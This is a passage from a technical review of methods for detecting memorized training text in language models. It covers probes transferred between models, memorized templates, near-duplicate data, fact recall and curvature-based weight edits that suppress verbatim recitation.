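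That is far better than direct transfer between Llama and Mistral, but AUROC understates the loss when it is near its ceiling. The transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation between the two groups' scores. AUROC also depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it doesn't show whether the old alarm threshold still works in the new model.

The maps also explained less of the variance in activations on the texts that mattered, with 13% to 47% on the truthfulness and sentiment texts compared with 48% to 70% on neutral text. A map fitted to ordinary sentences might similarly miss whatever is special about recitation. Adding some licences, speeches and lyrics to the fitting texts could guard against this, and they would not need labels.

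The forward map is the right one for transferring a direction used to push a model's activations rather than measure them. Sadeghi and Becker transferred such directions too, and in 11 of 12 cases the push lost more of its effect than the probe lost of its accuracy. Someone repeating Slonski's causal test on a new model therefore couldn't count on the old direction to stop recitation, even if the transferred probe still detected it.

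### Stitching Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, mapped activations between two models in the Pythia family, which Slonski also used. They jointly trained one affine map from layer 3 of Pythia 70M to layer 4 of Pythia 160M and another in the opposite direction. The training penalized each map's prediction error and any failure to recover the original activation after mapping it to the larger model and back. They chose the layers by how strongly the two models' activations correlated.

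They then mapped Pythia 160M's activations into Pythia 70M's activation space and applied probes trained on Pythia 70M. Averaged over eight two-way text classification datasets, these probes were about as accurate as ones trained directly on Pythia 160M.

These conditions are favourable because both models have the same tokenizer and training data. Chen and colleagues leave maps between model families to future work.

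The maps also lose a good deal of information that these probes evidently didn't need. One can see this by running the early layers of one model, mapping their output to the other model and running the other model's remaining layers, which is where the name "stitching" comes from. Pythia 160M has an average loss of 3.14 on web text and Pythia 70M has 3.60. Starting in the small model and finishing in the large one gives a loss of 3.99, and the opposite order gives 4.21, so both combinations predict text worse than either model alone.

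Chen and colleagues also looked at which kinds of information transfer between models. They split the activations of two sizes of GPT-2 into many separate features. Features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while those that respond to particular content tended to transfer either well or badly. A memorization signal could behave like either kind of feature, and the successful transfer of eight other classifications doesn't show which.

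### Describing a text by its distance from other texts

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They pick a few hundred texts, called anchors, and describe every other text by its angles to them. The angle between two activation vectors u and v is

angle = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖·‖v‖) )

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. To see why this helps, return to the toy model with a token at (2, 0), and add anchors at (1, 1) and (0, 3). The token's angles to them are 45 and 90 degrees. If a second model turns everything by 90 degrees, the token is at (0, 2) and the anchors are at (−1, 1) and (−3, 0), but the angles are still 45 and 90 degrees. A probe trained on the angles would not notice the turn.

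Real models differ by more than a rotation, so their angles agree only approximately. To avoid having to match layers between models, Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one vector before computing the angles. In Llama 3.1 8B, that vector has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, which are replaced by the vector's angles to 300 anchors. A model of any size is therefore described by 300 angles, in the same anchor order.

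Between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, this raised the average AUROC on the quiz tasks from 48.0% to 94.0%. Half of those tasks are easy because they involve predicting which option the model is about to choose, and the average on them was above 99%. The harder half involve identifying the correct option. The average on those was about 89%, and the lowest result was 62.9%.

The new model only has to process the anchors, of which there are 300 for the quizzes and for a mathematics task and 600 for the safety tasks. The labels come from the models used to train the probes, so none are needed from the new model. The table shows the transferred probe that had done best on the other training models, with results averaged over the models that Bakker and Louizos held out in turn.

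| What the probe predicts | AUROC, trained on the same model | AUROC, transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, general-knowledge quiz (MMLU) | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Correct answer, questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 89.1% | 73.1% |
| Unsafe completion (BeaverTails prompts) | 94.9% | 86.4% |
| Unsafe completion (Toxic-chat prompts) | 87.5% | 83.6% |
| Whether the model's solution to a maths problem will be correct | 81.8% | 78.0% |

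Some transferred probes failed completely, which the averages don't show. On TruthfulQA, probes from the other five models averaged 46.4% on Llama 3.2 3B, although a probe trained on that model did well. On the maths problems, a transferred probe reached only 52.4% on GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, while the model's own probe reached about 78.5%. Both models contained the information, but in a different place from the one the transferred probes read.

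Transfer within the Llama family worked in only one direction. A probe from the 1-billion-parameter model reached 94.8% on the 70-billion-parameter model, whose own probe reached 96.0%. The 70B model's probe reached 50.5% on the 1B model, but the 1B model was bad at the quiz, and its own probe reached only 68.2%. The small-to-large result is encouraging because auditors would mostly want to transfer probes in that direction, since small models are cheaper to run and large ones memorize more.

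Transferred probes do worse when false alarms have to be limited. At a false-positive rate of 10%, probes trained on the same model caught 82% of the unsafe completions in BeaverTails, while transferred probes caught 63.5%. Even a 10% rate would be far too high for detecting memorization, because if one passage in 1,000 is memorized, there would be about 100 false alarms for each memorized passage.

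Performance fell further when the dataset changed along with the model. A safety probe trained on BeaverTails had an AUROC of 65.1% on Toxic-chat in a new model. Toxic-chat prompts were further from the BeaverTails anchors than other BeaverTails prompts were, which suggests that anchors should resemble the texts an auditor will test. For memorization, the anchors should probably include licences, lyrics and speeches as well as ordinary prose.

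### Successors of the same model

Direct transfer is much more likely to work when one model is derived from the other. Fine-tuning starts from the original model's trained parameters, so the neurons keep their positions and the residual stream starts with the same orientation.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this with probes for harmful requests. The training set, XSTest, has 450 prompts that pair harmful requests with harmless ones in the same alarming vocabulary, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?". Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to the developer's chat version of each model and to a distilled version, which DeepSeek had made by training the base model further on 800,000 samples produced with its reasoning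 model R1.

The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed only slightly on XSTest, by −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, it changed by −1.5 to +5.3 points.

This fits the toy example, in which a turn of 35 degrees lowers the score from 2 to 1.64 and leaves the classification correct. For the distilled models, the turn alone would have left 82% to 86% of the distance between the average scores of safe and unsafe prompts, but the probes kept 88% to 98%.

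A probe that transfers well may still be detecting the wrong thing. On the second set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the requests that sound harmful but aren't, so part of what transferred was a reaction to alarming language. Similarly, a memorization probe that mostly recognized legal boilerplate could work as well on a chat model as on its base model, while making the same mistakes on both.

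A developer who wants to remove memorized text might train against the probe directly, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do. Rupa and Andy tried this on Pythia 70M, fine-tuning it so that memorized passages and their controls would have the same score along the probe's direction. In one evaluation, a fresh probe on the last layer then put every held-out text in the wrong class. The memorization signal was still present, because swapping the probe's two answers would make all of them right. An auditor who tests a probe on a successor model should therefore treat an accuracy far below 50% as a sign that the signal has been reversed.

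### The same passage in two models

Sentiment and harmfulness are properties of a text, so the correct label is the same for every model. A transferred probe can succeed on them just by detecting what a text is about. Memorization also depends on the model, so the correct label for the same text can differ between models.

Some of the transfer results do concern a model's own state. The anchored probes predicted which quiz option a new model would choose with an AUROC of at least 98.3%. This held even on TruthfulQA, where the models answered only 69% of the two-option questions correctly on average, so the probes can't have succeeded just by finding the right answer. Sadeghi and Becker also moved a probe for whether a model could answer a factual question, with labels from each model's own answers. It kept 89% to 96% of the margin by which the target's AUROC exceeded 50%. Model-specific information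 can therefore carry over to another model, though the failure on GPT-OSS shows that it doesn't always.

A fair test for memorization would use passages that only one of the two models has memorized, such as 100 memorized by model A but not B and 100 memorized by B but not A. Each passage's correct label for A is then the opposite of its label for B. A probe that only recognizes kinds of text labels each passage the same way in both models, so if it is correct on 80% of the passages in A, it is correct on 20% in B, and its average accuracy is always 50%. An average well above 50% would have to come from a difference between the two models' activations.

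The Pythia models suit this test because the released data list the memorized sequences for each model size. Even if the probe works on the second model, it might be detecting confidence rather than memorization, since each model is also more confident about the passages it has memorized. To check for this, the test set would need some passages that the second model can predict confidently without having memorized them.

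## Memorized formats and reworded passages

A probe trained to recognize recited text may also respond to memorized formats. Slonski found some evidence of this in the hand-checked sample of 1,000 sequences that the probe had flagged despite an average loss above 2. They fall into four groups:

| Kind of sequence | Share | Slonski's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A few tokens with a very high loss | 79.2% | Memorized |
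| Calls to action ("Click here to...") | 10.6% | Not memorized |
| Disclaimers ("By clicking next, you agree that we...") | 7.4% | Not memorized |
| Other | 2.8% | Unexplained |

In the largest group, the model predicted most of the text well but a few tokens very badly. Slonski explains that this often happens when a page follows a template with variable slots.

So the probe does respond to formats, but its score doesn't show that it has found a format. It averaged 0.91 on the doubtful sequences and 0.94 on text that it had correctly identified as memorized. It can't have singled out the slots as unmemorized either, because scoring even one token in five as 0 would have kept the average at or below 0.8. The labelling neuron has the same weakness, since it marked every token of these stretches as memorized, including the names.

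### Templates that the check leaves out

The 79.2% is a share of flagged text, so it doesn't show how many templates the probe misses. The sample also leaves out many templates that the probe may have flagged.

A shop page might read "Be the first to review the Alder Desk Lamp. Your email address will not be published", which is 16 tokens if each word counts as one. If the 13 fixed words each have a loss of 0.1 and the three words of the name each have a loss of 7, the average is 1.39, which is below 2. So if the neuron marks the whole page as memorized, the page joins the ordinary memorized examples. If the neuron crosses its threshold at the name, the stretches on either side have only six and seven tokens, and Slonski's ten-token rule drops both.

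Slonski also looked for misses by examining every sequence with an average loss below 1 that the probes had classified as neither memorization nor repetition. Each one had a known explanation. But the shop page's average loss of 1.39 is too high for this search and too low for the sample of 1,000, so both checks can miss a template with a short slot.

### Labels that depend on the loss

Slonski's remedy was to train new probes on labels that take the loss into account. Tokens in the unmemorized class keep a label of 0. Each token in the memorized class gets

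label = (1 − min(loss, 2)/2)²

The formula caps the loss at 2, so a token with a loss of 2 or more gets a label of 0. Below that cap, the label falls as the model gives the right token a lower probability. Slonski gives the example "from the information which you provide". If the model has fully memorized the text, it gives "provide" a probability near 1, for example 0.99, which makes the label 0.99. If it has partly memorized the text, it might give "provide" a probability of 0.8 and "supply" 0.1, which makes the label for "provide" 0.79.

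For a template, imagine a travel site with thousands of pages like this one:

"Find reviews, photos and prices for Marlow Quay Lodge in Port Ellery, Tasmania and book your next stay online today."

Suppose the model has stored the format but not this page, and count each word as one token again. The 14 fixed words have a loss of 0.1 and the six words that name the lodge and its location have a loss of 7:

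average loss = (14 × 0.1 + 6 × 7) / 20 = 2.17

label of a fixed word = (1 − 0.1/2)² = 0.90

label of a slot word = (1 − 2/2)² = 0

Under the old labels, all 20 words would count as memorized. The new labels separate the stored wording from the names. This helps a privacy auditor, who can ignore the boilerplate on a hospital form but needs to know whether the model has also stored the patient's name.

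The new probe's average score was 0.27 on the tokens that Slonski counts as misclassified, down from 0.91. On correctly identified memorized tokens it was 0.82, down from 0.94. This smaller drop is not a problem, because under the formula a score of 0.82 corresponds to a loss of 0.19, which is typical of recited text.

The larger drop is harder to interpret. A probe that reproduced its labels perfectly on the travel page would have an average score of 0.63. With the same two losses, the average would be 0.27 only if six of the 20 words were fixed, which doesn't fit a text with just a few bad predictions. Perhaps the fixed words of real templates are harder to predict than in this example, or Slonski averaged only over the badly predicted tokens. The new probe may also give low scores to the fixed words, which would mean it has become worse at detecting formats. The paper doesn't report separate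 scores for fixed words and slots.

It also doesn't establish what the right score would be. Slonski writes that the template sequences "are, in fact, memorized", but counts their lower scores as fewer misclassifications.

### What the new labels can hide

An average score doesn't show which parts of a text are memorized. The travel page's 0.63 could also come from a passage in which the model gives every token a probability of about 0.66. Someone using the probe would have to look at each token's score to tell a memorized format from an imperfectly memorized paragraph.

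Some memorized text also gets a low label. In Cooper and colleagues' whole-book tests, passages could count as memorized with an average loss of nearly 1. The formula gives a token with a loss of 0.97 a label of 0.27, the same as the new probe's average on the misclassified tokens.

The formula only corrects the old labels where the loss is high. If neuron 1857 wrongly marks an easily predicted disclaimer as memorized, and the loss is 0.1 per token, the label is still 0.90. Within the memorized class, the new labels also depend only on the probability the model gave the right token, so a probe can fit them better by giving more weight to coordinate 1668 or another sign of certainty.

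### Rewriting a memorized speech

Rewording a passage changes the words that a verbatim probe was trained to detect. To test the effect on the probe, Slonski took speeches that Pythia 1B has memorized, had them rewritten with synonyms, and placed five rewritten versions before each speech. The speech kept its original wording in one variant and was also reworded in another. The table gives the layer 15 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for this probe and for the separate repetition probe.

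| Text before the speech | Wording of the speech | Memorization score | Repetition score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original | 98.6 | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| Five exact copies | Original | 40.8 | 100.0 | Not reported |
| Five rewritten versions | Original | 47.2 | 44.6 | 0.92 |
| Five rewritten versions | Rewritten | 4.2 | Not reported | 1.26 |

The memorization probe detects almost nothing in the bottom row. But the model still predicted these rewritten famous speeches better than unmemorized speeches that Slonski rewrote in the same way. The loss was 1.26 on the famous speeches (a probability of about 0.28 per token) and averaged 1.7 on the unmemorized ones (about 0.18). Slonski concludes that a memorized speech remains partly memorized when rewritten, which would mean the probe missed this memorization.

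However, many words will appear in several of the five versions, so the model can predict them by copying from earlier in the prompt, whether or not it has memorized the speech. Such copying doesn't need an exact match. For example, Slonski's repetition probe detects the repeat when the title "Top Destinations to Visit in Europe" reappears in a web address with hyphens between the words. The low memorization score might therefore mean that the model was copying instead of recalling.

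The model has certainly memorized these speeches, yet the score falls from 98.6 to 40.8 when the prompt contains an exact copy, from which the model can take every word. A low score is therefore weak evidence against memorization if the prompt contains a version of the text.

Slonski describes the two mechanisms as a tug-of-war, but isn't certain that they compete. Part of the effect may come from the choice of labelling neuron. Slonski's hand-labelled texts included repetitions marked "not memorized", which favoured a neuron that responds in opposite ways to repetition and recitation. The choice of neuron can't explain why the model's predictions also changed. The original speech had a loss of 0.92 after five rewritten versions, compared with 0.15 on its own, so the predictions evidently depended partly on the rewritten versions and not just on the model's memory.

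A clearer test would give the model the rewritten speech with nothing before it. If it still predicted rewritten famous speeches better than rewritten unknown ones, copying from the prompt couldn't be the reason. It would also be necessary to check, ideally with a model that has never seen the speeches, that the famous ones aren't easier to predict in any wording. Slonski reports neither comparison.

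### Interrupting the wording

The probe worked better when Slonski kept the original words in order and inserted full stops between them. With a full stop after every word, the model became much worse at predicting the next word, but the probe still detected memorization.

With a full stop after every ten words, the model predicted almost every word correctly except the one right after each full stop. For example, in a memorized phrase that ends in "tears and blood", it normally predicts "blood" with certainty, but with a full stop before that word, it gave "blood" and "sweat" 50% each. So a small change to a memorized passage can disrupt the model's prediction of the next word without preventing it from reproducing the rest.

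Larger changes to the prompt disrupt recall more. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) altered the prompts of about 10,000 sequences from the Pile by inserting, deleting, replacing or shuffling tokens. They scored each continuation by the share of the original's two-token sequences that it contained, and counted a sequence as memorized if it scored above 0.5. Altering the prompt lowered the average score by 0.6 for memorized sequences but by only 0.01 for the others, whose scores were already too low to fall much. Still, the drop of 0.6 means that a model can fail to continue an altered prompt even though it has memorized the original.

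### Near copies get past exact filters

Developers often remove repeated text from training data to reduce memorization, and they can also block memorized text in a model's output. Both methods miss near copies if the software only looks for exact matches. Ippolito and colleagues compared models' output with the training data using looser measures of overlap and found that models often produce near copies. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) cites their paper, *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, for this finding.

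A few changed tokens can hide a repeated passage from a common type of training-data filter, which removes any run of 50 or more tokens that occurs elsewhere. Suppose someone divides a 100-token passage into four blocks of 25 and replaces one token in each. The longest unchanged run is then at most 48 tokens, which happens when the replacements fall at the start of one block and the end of the next. The filter therefore removes nothing, although 96% of the passage is unchanged.

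The model still learns from inexact copies. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on books containing made-up 100-token sequences, with ten versions of each. They measured how well the model's loss distinguished these sequences from similar ones the model had never seen. The AUROC was 90% with ten exact copies, compared with 59% for a single copy. With four tokens replaced in the copies it was 87%, and with 32 replaced it was 68%.

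### How much a near copy is worth

*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) extends this to four models from different developers. It expresses the effect of one near copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy, so a value of 1 means the model learns the original as well from a near copy as from an exact one. The results on replaced tokens cover all four models, and the other results are for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

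| How the near copy differs from the 100-token original | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| 1 random token inserted between every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 random tokens inserted between every 20 | 0.70 |
| The 20-token pieces scattered separately through the data | 0.48 |

The insertions are the closest thing to a template in this experiment. The model sees fixed text, then something that changes from copy to copy, then more fixed text. If it had only learned the fixed pieces separately, each near copy would have been worth 0.48. The values of 0.83 and 0.70 show that it also learned to connect them across the gap, which it would need to do to store a format with slots. But Shilov and colleagues used random tokens rather than realistic names, and they trained no probes.

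Shilov and colleagues also found that this kind of memory depends mostly on shared tokens and much less on shared meaning. Replacing words with alternatives that preserved the meaning led to only slightly more memorization than replacing them with unsuitable ones, and paraphrases helped mainly through the words they shared with the original. This suggests another explanation for Slonski's results on rewritten speeches, that the remaining memory is tied to the words the rewriting left unchanged. However, Shilov and colleagues trained on near copies and tested on the original, while Slonski did the reverse, testing rewritten versions on a model that had learned the original.

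Near copies are common in the data behind Slonski's probe. About 30% of the duplicated sequences that Shilov and colleagues collected from the Pile in 2024 had at least one near copy with at most four tokens replaced. In SlimPajama, which supplied Slonski's labelled tokens, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies has on average another 3,000 near copies with about 10% of the tokens edited, even though the dataset had already been deduplicated.

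Counting only exact copies can therefore badly underestimate a model's exposure to a text. Suppose a licence notice has five exact copies in the training data and 40 near copies with 10% of their tokens replaced. If each near copy is worth 0.6 of an exact one, the model's exposure is equivalent to about 29 exact copies. A researcher who counted only exact copies would class the notice as rare.

### Where templates end up in existing categories

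The published categories of memorization don't cover a format with stored wording. In the scheme of Prashanth and colleagues, reconstruction covers only repeating and counting patterns. If a continuation from the travel site contains only fixed words, it has thousands of exact copies and counts as recitation. If it includes the name of a lodge, it may have only one copy and count as recollection. The same page can fall into either category, depending on where the 32-token continuation starts.

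Prashanth and colleagues found that much of the recited text was boilerplate from web pages, and that the recollected code consisted largely of templates that their own definition of a template doesn't include. Recollection's share of the memorized sequences also grew more with model size than any other category's, from 4.49% in Pythia 70M to 11.34% in Pythia 12B. Part of this growth could come from formats rather than rarely seen passages, but we can't tell how much from the categories.

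Many templates are never categorized because the test for memorization requires 32 exact tokens. Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement excludes partial memorization. For example, a model that reproduces everything on the travel page except the lodge fails the test.

The attention classifiers of Dentan and colleagues are the closest existing work to a format detector, but they have a similar gap. Their "guess" category depends on overlap with the prompt, so a page whose format the model has memorized can count as either a guess or recall. It counts as a guess if the prompt contains another entry from the travel site, because most of the next entry repeats that one. If the prompt contains only the name of the lodge, the model has to supply the fixed wording from memory, and the page counts as recall.

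Dentan and colleagues also tried a separate category for code, because its strict syntax limits what can come next. The best four-category scheme included the code category but did much worse than the three-category scheme they adopted. They didn't try a category for web templates.

### Text that comes from another document

Formats matter in practice because models readily produce them. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched the complete training data of three open models for text the models had generated. When given the first 50 tokens of a training document, the models produced at least 50 tokens that matched the training data in 9.0% to 13.6% of cases. They reproduced the next 50 tokens of that document in only 1.0% to 2.2% of cases, so most of the long matches came from other documents and the usual continuation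 test would have missed them.

Some of these matches may be memorized formats, since a model that starts on one page of the travel site could easily continue with the fixed wording and another lodge's name. Barmina and colleagues don't report how many are of this kind. They did read 100 matched outputs per model that were generated without a prompt, favouring complete and long matches. For Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, about half were licences and code, and templated pages were also common. For OLMo 3 32B, 72 of the 100 were coding exercises and other code. A third model, trained further on Danish text, produced formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers.

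A model can also produce boilerplate after a prompt that is not in its training data. For example, it may follow a sentence from an academic text with an open-access licence notice. In such cases the prompt's genre seems to be enough to trigger a memorized format. The search tool finds exact and nearly exact wording but not paraphrases, so these figures don't cover reworded passages.

### Finding templates in a corpus

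A format detector needs examples of formats, and an exact search won't collect them because every page is slightly different. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) describes a way to search for patterns instead of words. It replaces each word with its part of speech, such as noun or adjective, and looks for sequences of four to eight of these labels that occur at least a chosen number of times. "A comfortable room with a view" and "an honest film about a marriage" both become

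article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, noun

and so count as the same template.

This definition is much too broad for memorized formats, because any fluent writer uses that pattern constantly and the two phrases share only one word. But the definition allows other substitutions, so one could keep the fixed words and replace only the names. The travel page would become "Find reviews, photos and prices for NAME in PLACE and book your next stay online today". If thousands of pages in the Pile reduce to the same string, that string is a format that a Pythia model could have memorized.

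### Scoring the wording and the slots separately

Finding a format in the corpus doesn't show that the model has stored it. One way to find out is to measure the loss on the fixed words and on the names separately, then replace the names with those of another lodge and measure the fixed words again. The pattern of results depends on what the model has stored:

| What the model has stored | Fixed words | Original names | Fixed words after changing the names |
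|---|---|---|---|
| The format | Low loss | High loss | Low loss |
| This page only | Low loss | Low loss | Higher loss |
| The format and this page | Low loss | Low loss | Low loss |
| Neither | Ordinary loss | High loss | Ordinary loss |

The replacement names must be equally plausible, because an absurd name could raise the loss on the following words for reasons unrelated to memorization. Ideally, they should also come from pages that were not in the training data, since the model might otherwise have memorized the replacement page too.

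As with verbatim text, the losses in the table are only "low" relative to a baseline. A researcher could write new templates as controls, such as "Read what guests say about NAME before you reserve a room in PLACE". If the model predicts the fixed words in these templates as well as those in the site's, it probably hasn't stored the site's wording.

A better baseline is a model with the same design and training that has never seen the format. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues provide suitable pairs of models, with one trained on ordinary English text and the other trained in the same way with added texts, such as book passages and biographies. If someone trained such a pair with an invented travel site in one model's data, the difference in loss on the fixed words would show how much that model had learned from the site.

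A probe for formats would then need two scores per token, one for stored wording and one for stored slot values. The wording score should be high for the fixed words on every lodge's page, while the slot-value score should be high for the names only if the model has memorized that lodge's page. Training should include unmemorized templates with the same layout, and the test should use templates from other sites, so that the probe can't succeed by recognizing travel pages.

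One could run part of this test on Slonski's existing probe, without retraining it, by using memorized template pages with their original names and again with new ones. The probe's high average score on the 1,000 doubtful sequences suggests that it would often still classify the new names as memorized. An auditor looking for leaked personal data would then get false alarms on the names, which are the words that matter for the audit.

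Even a probe that passed would leave one case unclear. A model that confidently places Port Ellery in Tasmania may have memorized the travel page, or it may have learned the town's location from other sources and be able to state it in different words.

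## Memorized facts

Suppose a model has stored the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia and states it in a new sentence. Slonski's probe would probably give that sentence a low score, because the labeling procedure did not count recalled facts as memorization.

### Facts as negative examples

Slonski hand-labelled examples of knowledge retrieval as "not memorized" to avoid choosing a neuron that only tracks certainty. These labels also favoured a neuron that stays on the unmemorized side of its threshold while the model recalls a fact. Slonski doesn't report how many of these examples there were or how the finished probe scores them.

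The ten-token rule makes it even harder for a fact to count as memorized. An answer like "Canberra" is only one or a few tokens long, so even if the labelling neuron crossed its threshold there, the stretch would be too short for the memorized class.

A recalled fact could easily become a negative example. Suppose a travel article contains the sentence "We drove south for three hours and reached the capital, Canberra, before noon". If the neuron marks the whole sentence as unmemorized, every token gets a label of 0, including "Canberra". The name gets a label of 1 only if it is part of a longer stretch that the neuron marks as memorized.

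The selection process favoured low scores on recalled facts, so a low score is not evidence that the model hasn't stored the fact.

Slonski's later probe, which uses labels based on the loss, has the same gap. The label formula applies only to tokens already in the memorized class, so a fact outside that class is still labeled 0 however confidently the model predicts it. The search for missed memorization probably didn't cover facts either, because Slonski accepted any other known mechanism as an explanation for low-loss text, and knowledge retrieval would presumably have counted.

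Slonski expects the general method to work for factual retrieval too. That would require a new probe, with recalled facts as its positive examples.

### From the subject to the answer

The best-known account of how a model recalls a fact comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used a method called causal tracing, which measures how much each activation contributes to an answer. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works like this:

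1. Run the model normally, save its activations and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. Repeat the noisy run many times, restoring a different saved activation each time, and measure how much of the probability returns.

The effect of an activation is

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and the activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

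For example, if noise lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.5, the effect of that activation is 0.4.

Meng and colleagues found large effects in the middle layers at the last token of the subject (here the end of "Needle"), where the MLPs mattered most, and in the later layers at the last token of the prompt. They concluded that the middle-layer MLPs retrieve information about the subject, and that attention then carries it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

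*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) later found that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer's weights to edit to change a fact. A large effect in causal tracing shows that a layer takes part in recalling the fact, but not that the fact is stored only there.

Causal tracing can also mix recall with guessing. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored the author's birthplace, or because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, built separate test sets for exact recall, rules of thumb such as judging by the name, guesswork and generic text completion. Their results confirmed that the middle MLPs are important for exact recall, but the late MLPs at the last token of the prompt were critical for guesses and rules of thumb.

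The middle MLPs also mattered for generic completions, so their involvement alone doesn't show that a model is recalling a fact.

Continuing a memorized passage seems to depend much more on the immediately preceding words than recalling a fact does. Slonski suggests that after "Twinkle, twinkle, little", the model retrieves "star" mainly from "little", which would explain why a full stop between the two words disrupts the prediction. The attention patterns that Dentan and colleagues found for recalled passages also fit this. Recalling a fact depends instead on its subject, which may be many words earlier and in a sentence of any form.

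A probe for facts may therefore need to use a different token. If the model retrieves information about the Space Needle at the end of its name, a probe on the last token of the prompt might detect only the result. A probe on the name has a different problem, because the model might retrieve several facts there before the prompt makes clear which one is relevant.

### Sorting a model's weights by curvature

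Recitation and factual recall may still share some of the model's weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by removing parts of the weights and measuring which abilities declined. Their method edits the model instead of scoring individual texts, so it is not a probe.

Loss curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. Near a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a small distance ε in some direction changes the loss by about

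change in loss = ½ · curvature · ε²

With ε = 0.1, a curvature of 100 raises the loss by 0.5, while a curvature of 0.01 raises it by only 0.00005.

For a single memorized text, the curvature is high in some directions because small changes to the weights along them ruin the recitation, but these directions differ from text to text. Suppose each of 1,000 memorized texts has its own direction with a curvature of 50, and changes along it hardly affect the other texts. Averaged over all the texts, the curvature in each of these directions is only about 0.05. A direction that every text uses, perhaps for grammar, might have a curvature of 2 for each text, so its average is also 2. The directions used for recitation are therefore flatter on average than those used for shared abilities.

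Calculating the curvature exactly is infeasible, because it requires a number for every pair of weights. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, that is a trillion numbers. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller matrices for each weight matrix W:

A = average of a·aᵀ

G = average of g·gᵀ

Here a is the list of activations entering W, and g is the gradient at its output, which measures how much the loss would change if each output changed slightly. In the example, A and G are each 1,000 by 1,000.

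The next step is to find the eigenvectors of A and G, which are the directions that each matrix only stretches or shrinks. The amount of stretching is the eigenvalue. If uᵢ and λᵢ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of G, and vⱼ and μⱼ are those of A, one can write W as a sum of components:

W = sum over all i and j of Cᵢⱼ · uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The approximate curvature of each component is λᵢ·μⱼ. The edit keeps components in order of decreasing curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and removes the rest. For example, if G has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The total is 20, so a 60% threshold keeps only the first component.

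Merullo and colleagues estimated A and G from about 20 million tokens of text without labelling any of it as memorized, but they needed memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. In OLMo 2 7B, they edited two of the MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, with a threshold of 60%.

### What the edit removed

To measure recitation, Merullo and colleagues gave the model 64 tokens of a memorized training passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. On passages not used to tune it, the edit cut the success rate from 99.9% to 3.4%. They also tested 512 famous quotations, asking for only the last eight tokens, and the success rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

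In the smaller OLMo 2 1B, the rates fell from 98.5% to 2.8% for the training passages and from 98.5% to 27.7% for the quotations.

The edit raised the 7B model's average loss on ordinary held-out text by about 0.18. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on each kind of task.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93% to 99% |
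| Factual questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3% to 16% |

TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, gives the clearest comparison because the model answered it both with and without a source text. The edit lowered the score from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page.

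Performance fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original model on naming a company's chief executive, but barely changed on naming a country's largest city. Merullo and colleagues ranked the types of fact by a rough proxy for frequency, taken from an older OLMo model with different training data. If the pattern holds, recall of a little-known person's address would fall more than recall of Australia's capital, and so behave more like recall of a recited passage.

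The edited model's drop in math performance seems to come largely from arithmetic errors. In one word problem, it wrote the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the original model had memorized such sums or calculated them with specialized weights that few other tasks use. Recalling facts and reciting memorized text might likewise both depend on rarely used weights without sharing a mechanism.

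Results from a comparison method, BalancedSubnet, suggest that verbatim recitation and factual recall are at least partly separable. The method uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to remove. It cut exact recitation of held-out training passages to 6.0%, while the model kept about 98% of its performance on TriviaQA and 97% on PopQA, both sets of factual questions. However, the model could still complete 60% of the quotations, so BalancedSubnet removed a narrower range of memorized text.

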